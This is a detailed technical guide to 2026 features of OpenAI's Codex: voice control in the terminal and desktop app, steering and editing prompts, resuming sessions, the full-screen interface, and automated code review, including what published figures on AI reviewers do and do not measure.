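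GPT-Live already powered voice in the desktop app. Older systems waited for the speaker to finish before replying, whereas GPT-Live processes sound continuously. According to Vaughan's *The Voice-First Agent Orchestration Guide* (2026), it determines many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause or pass work to another model. In July that model was GPT-5.5. BlogGeek.me's *OpenAI just changed how Voice AI is built* adds that this model can be swapped during a conversation, so OpenAI can offer a better coding model without retraining the voice model.

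The spoken report comes from a model that didn't write the code, and it compresses several minutes of work into a few words. It might leave out something the coding agent mentioned in its closing message, such as a skipped test, so the developer should read that message as well as the diff.

### From a held spacebar to `/voice`

In February 2026, spacebar dictation worked only for people who added `features.voice_transcription = true` to their settings, according to the release notes in *codex cli*. OpenAI was already building live conversation. A code change recorded in git.halfakop.ru's *Commit Graph* added a hidden `/realtime` command that started and stopped a voice session, and another change let developers choose a microphone and speaker.

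Linux users had to wait longer for the audio features. OpenAI's *tui*, a change to the terminal program's code from around April, shows that these features were then built only for other operating systems. This was odd, since so many of the program's users work on Linux.

In July, version 0.145.0 introduced realtime V3. According to Vaughan, the previous system returned the result of an action as text, which interrupted the conversation, and didn't keep audio in the conversation history. Realtime V3 could stream the coding agent's output through the terminal's normal display while the voice session continued.

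On 23 July, OpenAI brought ChatGPT Voice to its desktop app for macOS and Windows. Fortune (2026) reported that users could start several pieces of work from one conversation and keep talking while agents carried them out. In OpenAI's example, agents checked a calendar and an inbox to help plan a work trip while the user made coffee. Programmers could therefore direct Codex tasks by voice in the app two months before OpenAI announced the same for the terminal.

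Much of the remaining work was packaging the audio libraries that voice in the terminal depends on, which many computers don't have or have in the wrong place. The changes described in *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026* bundled those libraries for macOS, Linux and Windows, so that voice would work after an ordinary installation. Codex also checks the bundled files for damage or alterations at startup. By the end of the month, OpenAI announced `/voice` to every subscriber.

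Two later releases changed how Codex saves long conversations and how calls begin. According to the notes collected by Releasebot, Codex has saved completed speech to the chat history during long conversations since version 0.167.0. A developer whose terminal crashes after an hour should therefore still have most of the text.

Version 0.170.0, released on 18 November, added WebRTC negotiation for voice calls in the terminal. WebRTC is a set of standards for live sound and video, best known from video calls in web browsers. During negotiation, before anyone speaks, the two ends agree how to encode the sound and how to reach each other, according to OpenAI's account of its voice service.

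It is unclear how much this changed. *Voice-Driven Development* (Vaughan, 2026) says that Codex gained WebRTC in version 0.119.0 in April and has used it by default since then. OpenAI may have dropped WebRTC when it introduced realtime V3 and restored it later, or another part of Codex may have handled the negotiation until November. In either case, developers use the feature the same way.

### Two spoken requests on Omarchy

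A tester for the website Starry Hope tried voice control on 7 November 2026, using Codex 0.167.0 on Omarchy 4.5.0, a version of Linux aimed at developers. The tester pressed F8 in a Codex window, and a strip above the prompt showed that Codex was listening, with separate level bars for the microphone and Codex's voice. F9 muted the microphone.

The tester first said, "Switch my desktop theme to Nord, please." Codex acknowledged the request aloud and ran the command that changes the theme. The colours of the bar and the terminal changed, and Codex announced that it had finished. The whole turn took 17 seconds.

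The conversation was still open, so the tester could make the second request without pressing a key. The tester asked Codex to fix the one failing test in a small Python project called `greeter` and run the tests. Codex found that the `farewell()` function returned a goodbye message without the exclamation mark that the test expected. It added the mark, reran the tests and described the fix aloud. This turn took 14 seconds.

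The tester then checked the result without relying on the spoken report. In Codex, a line that starts with an exclamation mark runs as an ordinary terminal command, so the tester could do this in the same window:

```bash
!git -C greeter diff
!cd greeter && python -m unittest -v
```

The first command displayed the diff, which contained only the one-line change. The second ran the project's two tests, and both passed.

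This shows that the whole path from microphone to edited file worked on Linux, but it is very limited evidence of how well voice works for programming. The second task was a very easy bug to fix because the failing test specified exactly what the function should return. The tester also didn't have to pronounce any awkward names, since "greeter" is an ordinary English word and Codex found `farewell()` by itself. Two requests from one person are too few to estimate how often Codex mishears, and the guide doesn't give times for typing the same requests.

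### Can speech control several tasks?

In the desktop app, a developer can start tasks, check their progress and coordinate several agents through one voice conversation, according to OpenAI. *ChatGPT Voice Meets Codex* adds that developers can interrupt tasks by voice. A developer can have only one voice conversation at a time, but many tasks can run in the background.

The terminal was more limited in July, and may still be. The same article described its voice feature then as tied to a single session. In September, according to 杨, OpenAI presented the agents view rather than speech as the way to divide work among several agents. It is safest to assume that a spoken request goes to the session on screen. To direct another task, the developer opens it from the agents view and speaks there.

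Voice control was designed early on to let developers redirect a running task. The *codex cli* notes for February list a change that sent text from a live voice session to the agent as a new request or, if the agent was busy, as steering for the current task. OpenAI withdrew the change but restored it before the release. So if the developer says halfway through the email task that the date should go at the top, the agent should be able to adjust without starting again.

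Saying "stop" may not stop a task, because the speech model might treat it as a request to stop talking or pass it to the coding agent as one more instruction. Until someone tests this in the terminal, it is better to use the keyboard to stop an agent that is about to do damage.

Approval requests are the other open question. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Voice uses the tools and permissions of the part of the product the user has selected, so speaking doesn't give an agent extra rights. On the web and on phones, OpenAI says that spoken approval isn't supported and the user has to approve actions with the on-screen controls. *Hands-Free Agent Orchestration* (Vaughan, 2026) describes requests coming up during the conversation in the desktop app and the developer responding on the spot. The article came out a day after the launch, and its example is an illustration rather than a test.

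The Omarchy test doesn't show whether a developer can approve requests by voice in the terminal either. Omarchy starts Codex with an automatic approval reviewer, so a model would have answered any request before the tester had to. Someone who uses `/voice` without such a reviewer will probably have to use the keyboard for approvals. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants to work from across the room, but it prevents a colleague's "yes, go ahead" from authorising a command.

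### Who benefits from speaking

The strongest case for voice control is that it helps people who find typing painful. OpenAI Academy's *How Codex voice mode helps Jeremy Rose keep coding with less pain* (2026) profiles an OpenAI engineer who has had a repetitive stress injury for more than 20 years. Changing keyboards and posture often only moved the strain from one side of his body to the other. Ordinary dictation didn't help much with programming because it could handle English sentences but not symbols, file navigation or precise edits.

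With Codex, Rose can leave the symbols to the model. He asks to see a function, reads it on the screen and says what is wrong with it, or asks what happens if a user gets locked out. He still uses a mouse and keyboard, but far less. He prefers reading the answers to hearing them because he can more easily skim text and jump back to the part he needs.

Rose works on the Codex app and wrote the February change to the dictation model, and his employer published the account. His explanation of why voice became more useful once a model could write the code is still believable. A developer can now say "orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free" instead of spelling out every symbol in `if order_total >= 50:`.

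Speed is a weaker argument. If a developer speaks at 150 words a minute and types at 50, a 100-word explanation of how discounts should affect shipping would take 40 seconds to say and two minutes to type. For a ten-word request, the saving is only eight seconds, and one misunderstanding could cancel it. People may also say background that they wouldn't bother to type, such as why the shop has a rule and which customers complain about it. Neither Rose's account nor the Omarchy test measures whether this leads to better code or saves time overall.

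Developers can also use desktop Voice away from their desks by pairing an iPhone with the computer. A developer in the kitchen could ask for a progress report, but would still need a screen to review the code.

### Misheard names, colleagues and recordings

Names in code are a likely source of mistakes. `order_total`, `orderTotal` and `order-total` sound the same, and many projects contain names that aren't words. The coding agent can often work out which name the developer meant by searching the project. This is less likely to work when two existing names sound alike or when the agent has to create a new one. In those cases the developer should type the name or ask the agent to show it before making the change.

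The connection can also add errors. Willison quoted Luke Curley's complaint that WebRTC drops bits of speech to avoid delaying a call. Curley would rather wait another fifth of a second for an accurate prompt, since a garbled one produces a useless answer. His argument concerned browsers, where programmers can't change this behaviour, so it may not apply fully to Codex's own program. Still, a poor connection could harm a spoken request more than a typed one, because typed text arrives complete or not at all.

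References such as "that task" become harder to interpret as the number of tasks grows. If three agents are working on the web shop and the developer says "run that test again", the speech model could pick the wrong one. Short names help, as they do in the agents view, so "in checkout tests, run the empty basket test again" is much clearer. On a Mac, developers can also turn on screen context in the desktop app and say "take a look at this" to share the window in front of them. In the terminal, developers are more likely to give a clear instruction to the wrong session than to give an ambiguous one.

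Live voice mode can also cause problems in shared offices. OpenAI designed it mainly for one speaker and warns that it may respond when people are talking to each other. Headphones and a quieter room help, and users can tell it to wait until they ask for a response, though a long pause may still trigger one. Unwanted responses are riskier with a coding agent than in an ordinary chat, because the agent could treat an overheard "we should just delete that table" as an instruction, so it makes sense to mute the microphone between requests.

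The audio also leaves the computer. OpenAI keeps audio clips from live ChatGPT Voice conversations for 30 days and doesn't train on them unless the user chooses to share them. It may train on the transcripts, depending on the plan and settings. A company should ask whether these ChatGPT Voice rules also cover `/voice` before its developers discuss customers or unreleased products aloud. Colleagues whose voices are picked up may not have agreed to being recorded or to how the recordings are used.

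According to OpenAI's release notes for its Business plan, desktop Voice in Work and Codex uses about 6 credits a minute, in addition to the credits used by the tasks themselves. An hour of talking would therefore add about 360 credits.

Claude Code also has a `/voice` command, but it turns on dictation. According to Anthropic's *Voice dictation*, speech appears in the prompt as the developer talks, so they can mix spoken and typed words in one message. They hold a key while speaking, or tap it once to start and again to send. Dictation also works in Claude Code's agent view, where the developer selects a background session and dictates a reply to it. This is less convenient for someone who can't easily use a keyboard, but the developer chooses the session before speaking. If they use the hold method, they can also correct a misheard name before sending.

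## How do prompt editing, session resuming and the full-screen terminal work?

A developer who returns to an agent after half an hour has to work out what they asked for, what the agent did and what should happen next. If they are running several agents, they may have read three other conversations in the meantime. Anthropic's Claude Code had added recaps by May 2026 for people who step away or have too many tabs open to remember what they were doing, according to thezvi in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*. Codex users mostly work from the conversation itself, which they can correct, reopen and search.

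### Correcting, queueing and steering

In May 2026, before the refresh, OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* gave these keys for the composer. Developers can reassign shortcuts with `/keymap`.

| What the developer wants to do | Key |
|---|---|
| Give a running agent new instructions (steering) | Enter |
| Hold a message until the agent has finished (queueing) | Tab |
| Write a long prompt in a separate text editor | Ctrl+G |
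| Bring back an earlier draft | Up or Down |
| Search earlier prompts | Ctrl+R |
| Edit a message already sent | Esc twice, with the composer empty |

Steering affects the current turn, which is everything Codex does between a developer's message and its own closing message. Queued text starts the next turn. If an agent is rewriting the web shop's order email and starts editing the invoice template by mistake, the developer should steer it at once. If they only want a German version of the email afterwards, they can queue that request.

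Developers can also queue slash commands and terminal commands. Codex doesn't interpret a queued command until its turn comes, so typing errors don't show up until then. If a queued command opens a menu, the menu stays open until the developer responds.

Queueing dates from August 2025, when NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.24.0* listed it alongside editing of earlier messages. Steering became a permanent part of the composer in February 2026, according to GitClear's *Codex*. OpenAI was still fixing the timing of interruptions this autumn. According to Releasebot, version 0.165.0 stopped queued agent messages from restarting work the developer had interrupted, and version 0.169.0 stopped delayed interruptions from affecting a later turn.

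Before version 0.167.0, deleting the first words of a draft could leave an exclamation mark at the front, which turned the message into a terminal command. Such a draft now remains an ordinary message.

### What happens when a developer edits an earlier message?

Pressing Esc twice opens the last message for editing, and further presses go back to older ones. When the developer presses Enter, Codex forks the conversation at that point. The fork carries over only what came before the edited message, so the model no longer sees the original wording or the work that followed. The original session should survive, since OpenAI calls this a fork, but a developer who wants to be certain can run `/fork` first.

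Rewinding the conversation doesn't rewind the files. If the agent changed five files after the original message, all five still contain the changes, and OpenAI leaves it to the developer to reverse them with Git. The agent no longer has a record of writing that code, so it may assume that the developer wrote it and build on it. Git can't reverse actions outside the project, such as sending an email or deleting rows from a database.

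Editing therefore works best before the agent has changed anything. After that, sending a new message that explains the mistake is often easier, because the agent still has a record of its changes and can undo them selectively. However, the mistaken instruction stays in the conversation and may still influence the model.

Developers can use `/side` to open a side conversation for a question that shouldn't affect the work, such as why the agent changed a tax calculation. The side conversation starts with a copy of the main one but adds nothing to it. An optional layout introduced in November shows the two next to each other, and developers can reopen saved side conversations after restarting Codex.

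### Finding and reopening a session

Codex stores its session transcripts on the developer's computer, in `~/.codex/sessions/`. There are several ways to reopen one from the shell:

```bash
codex resume          # choose from this folder's recent sessions
codex resume --all    # include sessions from other folders
codex resume --last   # reopen this folder's latest session
```

Inside Codex, `/resume` opens the same kind of list. Developers who remember only a phrase from a session can search the text of saved conversations, a feature that GitClear dates to 26 May 2026. In October, OpenAI added a repository filter to the list, which helps when a project's sessions are spread over several worktrees. According to oaoage, links to saved conversations have opened directly in the terminal since version 0.172.0.

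If a session is missing from the list, the developer may be in a different folder or signed in to a different account. Version 0.168.0 began filtering new local sessions by ChatGPT account, which could confuse someone who uses one account for work and another at home.

A resumed session brings back the transcript, the agent's earlier plans and the developer's approvals. It doesn't restore the project to its earlier state. If a colleague has changed `checkout.py` overnight, the agent's knowledge of that file is out of date, and the developer should ask the agent to reread it.

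The model may also have access to less of the conversation than the developer can read on the screen. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces the early part of a long conversation with a summary, which may omit details. It does this automatically or when the developer types `/compact`. Version 0.166.0 fixed a bug in counting the model's text that could make Codex summarize the conversation too early after a resume or fork.

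### Permissions after a resume

OpenAI has needed several releases to restore settings reliably. *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026* described a fix for a bug that could let server settings overwrite personal preferences, such as keyboard shortcuts, when a developer reconnected or forked a session. Version 0.166.0, released on 29 October, preserved approval and permission settings when a session was resumed or forked. Version 0.170.0 fixed permission updates that could remove existing sandbox restrictions. In version 0.172.0, `codex exec resume`, which continues a session from a script, began restoring the sandbox permissions, the working folder and the other folders the agent may use.

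These fixes spare developers from setting everything up again, but they also preserve broad permissions. An agent given full access for one job in the evening may still have it the next morning. `/status` shows the approval policy and the folders the agent can write to, so it is worth running before the first new instruction.

### After an interruption or crash

If the developer reopens a session while the background server is still closing it, Codex now retries the connection. Before September, it reported that the conversation was unavailable. The developer can also use `codex queue --resume` to send a message that resumes a session the server has unloaded from memory.

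Since version 0.167.0, when a session can't resume, the developer can still read its transcript, and Codex can prepare a prompt for continuing the work in a new session. The developer can edit this prompt before sending it and should check that it includes any decisions made late in the old conversation.

Since 10 November, the desktop app has automatically resumed local chats after a crash if they were active in the past 24 hours and belong to the same account. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had made the app ask the user first. Automatic resumption saves time if the crash interrupted a harmless edit, but if it interrupted a database update, most people would want to see how far the update got before the agent continued. In the terminal, the developer can resume the session and look at the changes with `/diff` before telling the agent to continue.

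### Correcting yesterday's instruction

On Monday evening, the web shop's developer typed "Remove old orders from the account page" and went home. They meant that customers should no longer see orders more than a year old. On Tuesday morning they run `codex resume --all`, because the session was in a worktree, and learn from the closing message that Codex has written a nightly job that deletes those orders from the database.

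`/diff` shows one changed file, `schedule.py`, and a new one, `delete_old_orders.py`. The developer first makes sure that the job hasn't run. It hasn't, so the damage is limited to the two files. The developer then opens another terminal window in the worktree's folder and sets the changes aside:

```bash
git stash --include-untracked
```

The command returns the worktree to its last commit but keeps a copy of the changes in case any are useful later. It is safe here because the developer committed all earlier work before Monday's request. Otherwise, the command would have set that work aside too.

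Back in Codex, the developer presses Esc twice and changes the message to "Hide orders more than a year old on the account page, but keep them in the database." They press Enter, and the agent starts again with clean files and a conversation that doesn't mention deletion.

The developer could instead have sent a correction and asked the agent to remove its two changes. That would have been better if Monday's session had also produced work worth keeping.

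### Reading a long conversation

The full-screen interface keeps the composer at the bottom of the window, below the conversation, so the developer can look through an old answer while writing the next message. A terminal normally saves only a limited number of past lines, known as scrollback, and a long agent session can exceed that limit. Full-screen Codex loads earlier history itself. It can also draw diagrams and formulas, which a plain terminal would show as code.

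Commands, their output and diffs usually make up most of a session's text, and developers often need little of it on a first reading. The "Collapse turn details" setting, added in version 0.169.0, hides the completed activity under each prompt and leaves the answers visible. Developers can then read the requests and answers, and open the details only where an answer looks doubtful. Search still covers the hidden tool output, so a search for `delete_old_orders.py` could find the command that created the file. Developers can also expand the details of a proposed edit while Codex waits for permission to make it.

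Version 0.166.0 added keyboard controls for searching the transcript and selecting text in it by word, line or page. Ctrl+L clears the display, but earlier messages remain available through Ctrl+T. `/clear`, which is easy to confuse with Ctrl+L, starts a new conversation.

### Copying, scrolling and tmux

All this requires Codex to take over work that the terminal normally does. Most commands add lines to the terminal's ordinary display, where the user can scroll back and select text with the mouse. Full-screen programs such as the text editor Vim use a separate display called the alternate screen. According to OpenAI's design note *tui alternate screen*, this provides a clean, dedicated space for the conversation and keeps Codex's output out of the terminal history. But the alternate screen has no scrollback, and a program that handles mouse movements can prevent ordinary text selection.

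OpenAI learned this from complaints in 2025. Codex was then a full-screen program, and bolinfest, one of its developers, explained in a bug report that users could have either normal mouse selection or mouse scrolling. bolinfest conceded that the command for switching from scrolling to selection was obscure. Willison, in *codex upgrade*, was surprised that a terminal program could disable copy and paste. OpenAI dropped the full-screen display that summer, and NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.11.0* announced that copying and the terminal's own scrolling worked again.

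The company soon tried another approach in an experiment called TUI2. *WIP* describes a design in which Codex managed the history, scrolling, selection and copying so that all four matched the conversation on screen. OpenAI dropped this too in January 2026. McKinney wrote in *feat(tui): retire the tui2 experiment* that it copied code accurately and adjusted long lines well when the window changed size, but was hard to make feel natural across so many terminals, operating systems and input devices. The September interface returned to much the same idea, so users with unusual setups are the most likely to run into problems.

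Several options deal with the common ones:

| Problem | What to try |
|---|---|
| The mouse doesn't select text | Hold Alt while dragging in iTerm, a Mac terminal; other terminals may use another key |
| Copying the latest answer | `/copy` or Ctrl+O |
| Formatting gets in the way of selecting and copying | `/raw` or Alt+R |
| The terminal's own scrolling doesn't work | Start Codex with `--no-alt-screen` |
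| Images don't appear inside tmux | Set tmux's `allow-passthrough` option to `all` |

The scrolling option came from users of Zellij, a program that divides one terminal window into several panes. Zellij follows the rule that the alternate screen has no scrollback and offers no way to change this. Januschka (2026), in *Agent IDE*, therefore made Codex detect Zellij and avoid the alternate screen there. Users of other terminals can make the same choice permanent by setting `tui.alternate_screen` to `never`. OpenAI still listed both options on 2 September, but that was before the refresh, so they are worth checking in the current version.

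tmux does a similar job to Zellij and also keeps programs running after the terminal window closes. It sits between Codex and the terminal, where it can block the codes that display images. The setting in the table lets them through, but OpenAI's notes mention it only for two terminals, Ghostty and Kitty.

When copying fails, it isn't always clear whether Codex or the terminal is the cause. In *Can't copy from terminal when using Codex in terminal*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that copying had failed with a warning that nothing was selected. Cursor's support staff suspected Codex's interface, but they had previously fixed a similar bug in Cursor. Running Codex in another terminal is a quick way to narrow down the cause.

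Anthropic has made a similar tradeoff in Claude Code. Its full-screen mode removes flicker and keeps memory use steady in long conversations, because it draws only the messages in view. Anthropic labels the mode a research preview and has kept the older display. Users can switch between the two during a conversation with the `/tui` command.

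## How does the new code review work, and what does automated review catch?

A developer running several agents may have several diffs to review, and Codex can read them first and point out possible faults. At DevDay, OpenAI added a code review feature to the ChatGPT desktop app. A developer can use it to read a summary of a change, go through the diff, ask Codex about anything suspicious and send comments to a GitHub pull request or GitLab merge request. Codex can also review changes in the terminal and on GitHub.

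Code review checks a change before it joins the main version of a project, whereas the automatic approval reviewer judges an agent's actions before they happen.

### Reviewing a change in the desktop app

Some of the desktop app's review features are older than DevDay. According to *Four Surfaces, One Reviewer* (Vaughan, 2026), the app gained PR Chat in July, in version 26.707. PR Chat shows reviewers' comments beside the diff and lets the developer accept, edit or reject proposed patches. To use it, the developer needs to have the pull request's branch checked out, and Codex needs access to GitHub.

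Support for GitLab matters because OpenAI had offered GitLab users much less. In *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, OpenAI told teams that didn't use GitHub's cloud service to build their own reviewer by running Codex CLI in GitLab's automation or a similar system.

Suppose the `order-emails` agent has opened a pull request for the web shop's new email template. The developer reads the summary to see which files changed and why. In the diff, they notice that the template inserts the customer's name directly into the email, and they wonder what happens if someone signs up with HTML as their name. They ask Codex, which searches the project and answers that the template library makes such text harmless by default. The developer then asks which setting controls this and checks it, because the template has a real fault if the setting is off.

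They can then comment on the line. Comments meant for Codex don't start any work by themselves, so OpenAI recommends a follow-up message asking Codex to address them and keep the changes small. Colleagues also see comments sent to the pull request, so it's better to raise uncertain concerns with Codex first.

According to Releasebot, OpenAI fixed the app on 27 October so that selecting a finding opens the correct line of the diff and keeps it in view while the rest loads. Before that, a developer could have read a warning about one line while looking at another.

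### Automatic reviews, `@codex review` and `/review`

The main difference between the ways to start a review is who sees the result:

| How the review starts | What Codex reviews | Where the findings appear |
|---|---|---|
| `/review` in the terminal | Uncommitted changes, a commit or the difference from another branch | In the session, as a separate turn |
| `@codex review` in a comment on GitHub | A pull request | On the pull request |
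| Automatic review | Each new pull request | On the pull request |

A developer can use `/review` to catch a mistake before anyone else sees it. In the desktop app, the same command shows its findings beside the relevant lines. The developer can also tell Codex what to look for, such as mistakes in the shop's tax calculations.

Reviews on GitHub need more setup, because someone has to connect the repository to Codex Cloud and turn on code review in the Codex settings. The *Codex Manual* lists automatic review as a feature of the $20 Plus plan, but not of the cheaper plans. A comment such as `@codex review for security regressions` can narrow the review. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* also gives a separate command for security reviews, `@codex security review`.

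Codex grades its findings by priority and posts only those in the two most serious grades, P0 and P1, on GitHub. This keeps minor remarks, such as those about variable names, out of the review. Codex may therefore have found less serious problems even when it posts no comments.

When a review finds a problem, a developer can post a comment such as `@codex fix the P1 issue` to start a cloud task, which can push a correction to the pull request if Codex has permission. AgentPedia (2026), a guide to coding tools, advises developers to read the resulting diff and run the usual checks, because an agent wrote the correction too. Automatic review runs when someone opens a pull request for review, so it is sensible to request another review after later commits.

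None of these reviews decides whether a change can be merged. GitLab's *Unblock agentic software delivery with governed code review* (2026) argues that comments on a diff don't give an organisation enforceable rules, and that every merge request needs a check tied to approvals and security findings. GitLab sells such a check for $0.25 a review, so it has an interest in arguing this, but it is right about enforcement. OpenAI also calls Codex an additional reviewer and leaves enforcement to tests, protected branches and required approvals.

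### One finding, from the changed line to the decision

Some faults are invisible in a diff because the reason for the old code lies elsewhere. Suppose the web shop sends each order to a warehouse, whose packing program reads the data by field name. An agent tidying up the code makes this change:

```diff
-    "ship_by": order.ship_by,
+    "dispatch_by": order.ship_by,
```

The new name is arguably clearer, and every test passes because none of them involves the warehouse's program. Luckily, the developer has written a rule in `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that Codex reads both when it writes code and when it reviews it:

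```markdown
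## Code Review Rules

### Warehouse data
- Flag any renamed or removed field in the order data sent to the
  warehouse. Its packing program reads these fields by name.
  Safe path: keep the old field and add the new one beside it.
```

The developer opens a pull request, and the automatic review posts a P1 finding on the changed line. According to the finding, the warehouse's program reads `ship_by`, so orders would arrive without a shipping date. The review suggests keeping the old field or sending both fields, and cites the rule.

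The developer still has to check whether this is true. Codex can't confirm it from the code, because the packing program isn't in the shop's repository, and the rule may be out of date. The developer checks the warehouse's current instructions, which still list `ship_by`. Sending both fields would work, but nobody needs the second one, so the developer restores the old line. If the warehouse had switched to the new name last month, the right decision would have been to dismiss the finding and correct the rule.

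The example is based on one in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026), where renaming an internal notification would stop Codex Cloud from receiving it, because Codex Cloud listens for the old name. OpenAI introduced custom review rules in July. A rule in the project's main folder applies to the whole project, and one in a subfolder applies only to the code there, so a payments team can add rules that don't affect reviews of the search page.

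Broad review rules create noise. "Check API compatibility" could apply to almost any change, so AgentPedia would replace it with a rule that names the kind of field to protect and a safe way to change it. Formatting should be left to an automatic formatter, which applies the same standard every time. Srikanth suggests testing a rule on one change that breaks it, one similar change that doesn't and one unrelated change.

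OpenAI tested the idea on a set of changes with known rule violations. Codex found 98% of them with rules, compared with 58.3% in the baseline. The gap is large enough that rules probably help, but 98% isn't a general detection rate, because the test counted violations of rules that OpenAI had supplied. AgentPedia also points out that OpenAI didn't publish the number of test cases, the model version or separate results for safe changes. Without results for safe changes, readers can't tell how often Codex raises false alarms.

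### What the companies' own figures measure

To measure the share of faults a reviewer finds, researchers need code changes whose faults they already know. Checking how many of the reviewer's comments are right is much easier, and companies often report some version of this measure.

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5-Codex, a model trained specifically for code review. Experienced engineers judged review comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, this model's comments were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. This is useful evidence about false alarms, but judging comments can't show how many faults the model missed.

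Anthropic launched a competing service for Claude Code in March 2026. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others check each finding to remove false alarms, and the service ranks what remains by severity. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic ਨੇ Claude Code ਵਿੱਚ ਲਾਂਚ ਕੀਤਾ Code Review ਸਿਸਟਮ* (2026) reported the results of Anthropic's use of it on its own code:

- The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.
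- The service found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems, and in 31% of those under 50 lines.
- Fewer than 1% of the findings were wrong.

The first figure shows that the service commented more often than people had, but it is little evidence of how many faults remained. The third is impressive, but it may be too low if it depended on engineers reporting false alarms, because busy engineers may ignore them. The figures for large changes are hard to interpret without knowing how many faults the code contained. An average of 7.5 problems found in more than 1,000 lines is fewer than one per 130 lines, which could mean that the code was good or that the service missed a lot.

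Anthropic also described an engineer who changed a single line that looked routine. The service warned that the change would break authentication in a live product, and the engineer fixed it before merging. People tend to approve one-line changes quickly, so an automated first review is clearly useful for them.

The reviewer's design makes a large difference. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, first gave a model a diff and asked it to find bugs. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a flood of vague suggestions, invented syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. The company then built a system with up to seven reviewers, each focused on an area such as security or performance, and a coordinator that removes duplicates, judges severity and posts one comment. It has run the system on tens of thousands of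 merge requests and lets it block merges over serious problems. Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs with "impressive accuracy".

### What independent researchers have found

Independent studies show more about what happens around automated review than about how many faults it finds. CR-bench, a benchmark for code review agents, is an exception. Vaughan (2026) explains in *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* that agents tested on it were weak at judging whether code would be easy to maintain and whether it followed a project's conventions. Both judgments depend on knowledge that a diff rarely contains, which is consistent with OpenAI's result for review rules.

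It is also unclear whether developers act on the comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex from 341 Python projects on GitHub, and describes developers' responses as underexplored. It cites an earlier figure from Google, where developers resolved 7.5% of all review comments with edits suggested by a machine-learning system. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which a system converted up to 31% of reviewers' comments into successful code changes. Both figures concern carrying out a review comment, which is a separate skill from finding the fault.

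*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) has better data on how people review code written by agents. It used the same collection of agent pull requests as Xu and colleagues' study of conflicts. GitHub had no record of any review for 61.38% of the pull requests, and agents had written 71.58% of the 39,122 review comments on the rest. Some maintainers will have read the code without leaving a comment, so 61.38% is an upper limit on the share that nobody checked. The data is from 2025, and both the agents and people's habits have changed since.

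Haider and Zimmermann's *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent pull requests. Correctness was the most common theme, but reviewers also raised documentation, code structure, style, testing and security. A Codex review on GitHub would leave out most of the smaller complaints because of its priority filter, so someone else has to make them or the team has to decide they don't matter.

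Some faults remain after all of this. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study of problems that can be found by static analysis, which examines code without running it. Of the problems that agents introduced, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Many such warnings are trivial, so this isn't a rate of serious bugs. But ordinary, cheap tools can find these problems, which is a reason to run them before paying for a model's review.

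### Does automated review relieve the human reviewer?

OpenAI's argument for automated review starts with the amount of code. The company's weekly pull requests more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, and each has to wait for a reviewer who knows what to look for. A quick first review reaches the author while the change is still fresh in their mind. At Cloudflare, the median wait for a first review had often been hours, whereas Anthropic's review service takes about 20 minutes on average.

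This shortens the wait, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At that rate, a team that went from 100 human-written pull requests a month to 200 by agents would have about 2.24 times as many review rounds, if nothing else changed. The rounds may be shorter, since an agent can revise its code in minutes, and the AI-generated changes in the study may have been harder to begin with. Still, an automated reviewer would have to remove more than half of the rounds done by people to return the team to its earlier number of review rounds.

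The reviewer's comments also take time to read, and a false alarm can take longer than a real fault because the developer has to establish that nothing is wrong. In the warehouse example, the review itself took no effort from the developer, but checking the finding meant looking up another company's instructions. The check was worthwhile because orders would otherwise have lost their shipping dates. Such checks would be less worthwhile if only one in ten found a real fault.

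In *Codex now generally available* (2025), OpenAI said that Codex reviewed almost every pull request at the company and that its engineers merged 70% more pull requests each week. But those engineers were also using Codex to write code, so the increase doesn't show how much the reviews contributed.

Anthropic's reviews cost $15 to $25 on average, 60 to 100 times GitLab's flat rate. PC Gamer's *Claude can now check its own code* quotes the head of AI at the software company Hedgineer, who saw convenience as the service's only advantage over Anthropic's open-source tool for running Claude on GitHub. An Anthropic employee replied that the new service uses more computing power and tends to catch harder bugs. That is plausible, but running both on the same pull requests would settle it.

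Automated review therefore helps most when it runs before a person reviews the change. It can find a missing check or a broken calculation, which leaves the human reviewer more time to consider whether the change should be made at all. The team saves little time, however, if it starts opening twice as many pull requests.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

When Codex reviews code it wrote, it may miss the errors it tends to make. For example, it may write code that wrongly relies on a library function to round prices up, then approve that code because it makes the same mistake in review. Human reviewers also have blind spots, but two people are less likely to have the same ones.

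One remedy is to give the reviewer a fresh context, without the author's earlier reasoning. An agent that has spent an hour on one explanation of a bug still has that explanation in its context when it rereads the code. A developer can avoid this by opening a new session in the same worktree and running `/review` there. But the new session won't know what the developer originally asked for unless they include it. In the earlier case of the misunderstood request to "remove old orders", a reviewer who saw only a tidy, well-tested deletion job might have found nothing to criticise.

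Reviewing code with a different model should help more with errors about how a library or language works. GitLab lets customers choose which model reviews their code, and anyone can ask Claude Code to review a change Codex made. But models are trained on much of the same public code, so they may share some mistakes.

None of the figures above measures either remedy. OpenAI's test used known rule violations, which are different from the errors a model makes unprompted, and Anthropic's results don't separate code that Claude wrote from code that people wrote. The size of the problem is unknown. A team could get a rough answer by collecting 20 bugs that an agent introduced and someone later fixed, then giving the original diffs to the same model in a fresh session and to a different model. Twenty cases would be too few to detect a small difference, but enough to detect a large one, such as one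 reviewer finding 15 bugs and the other five.

OpenAI's rules test suggests that some missed faults are unrelated to the model's habits. The baseline missed about 42% of the expected findings because it lacked the rules or didn't apply the same standard unprompted. A second model that didn't know about the warehouse would probably have approved the renamed field too.

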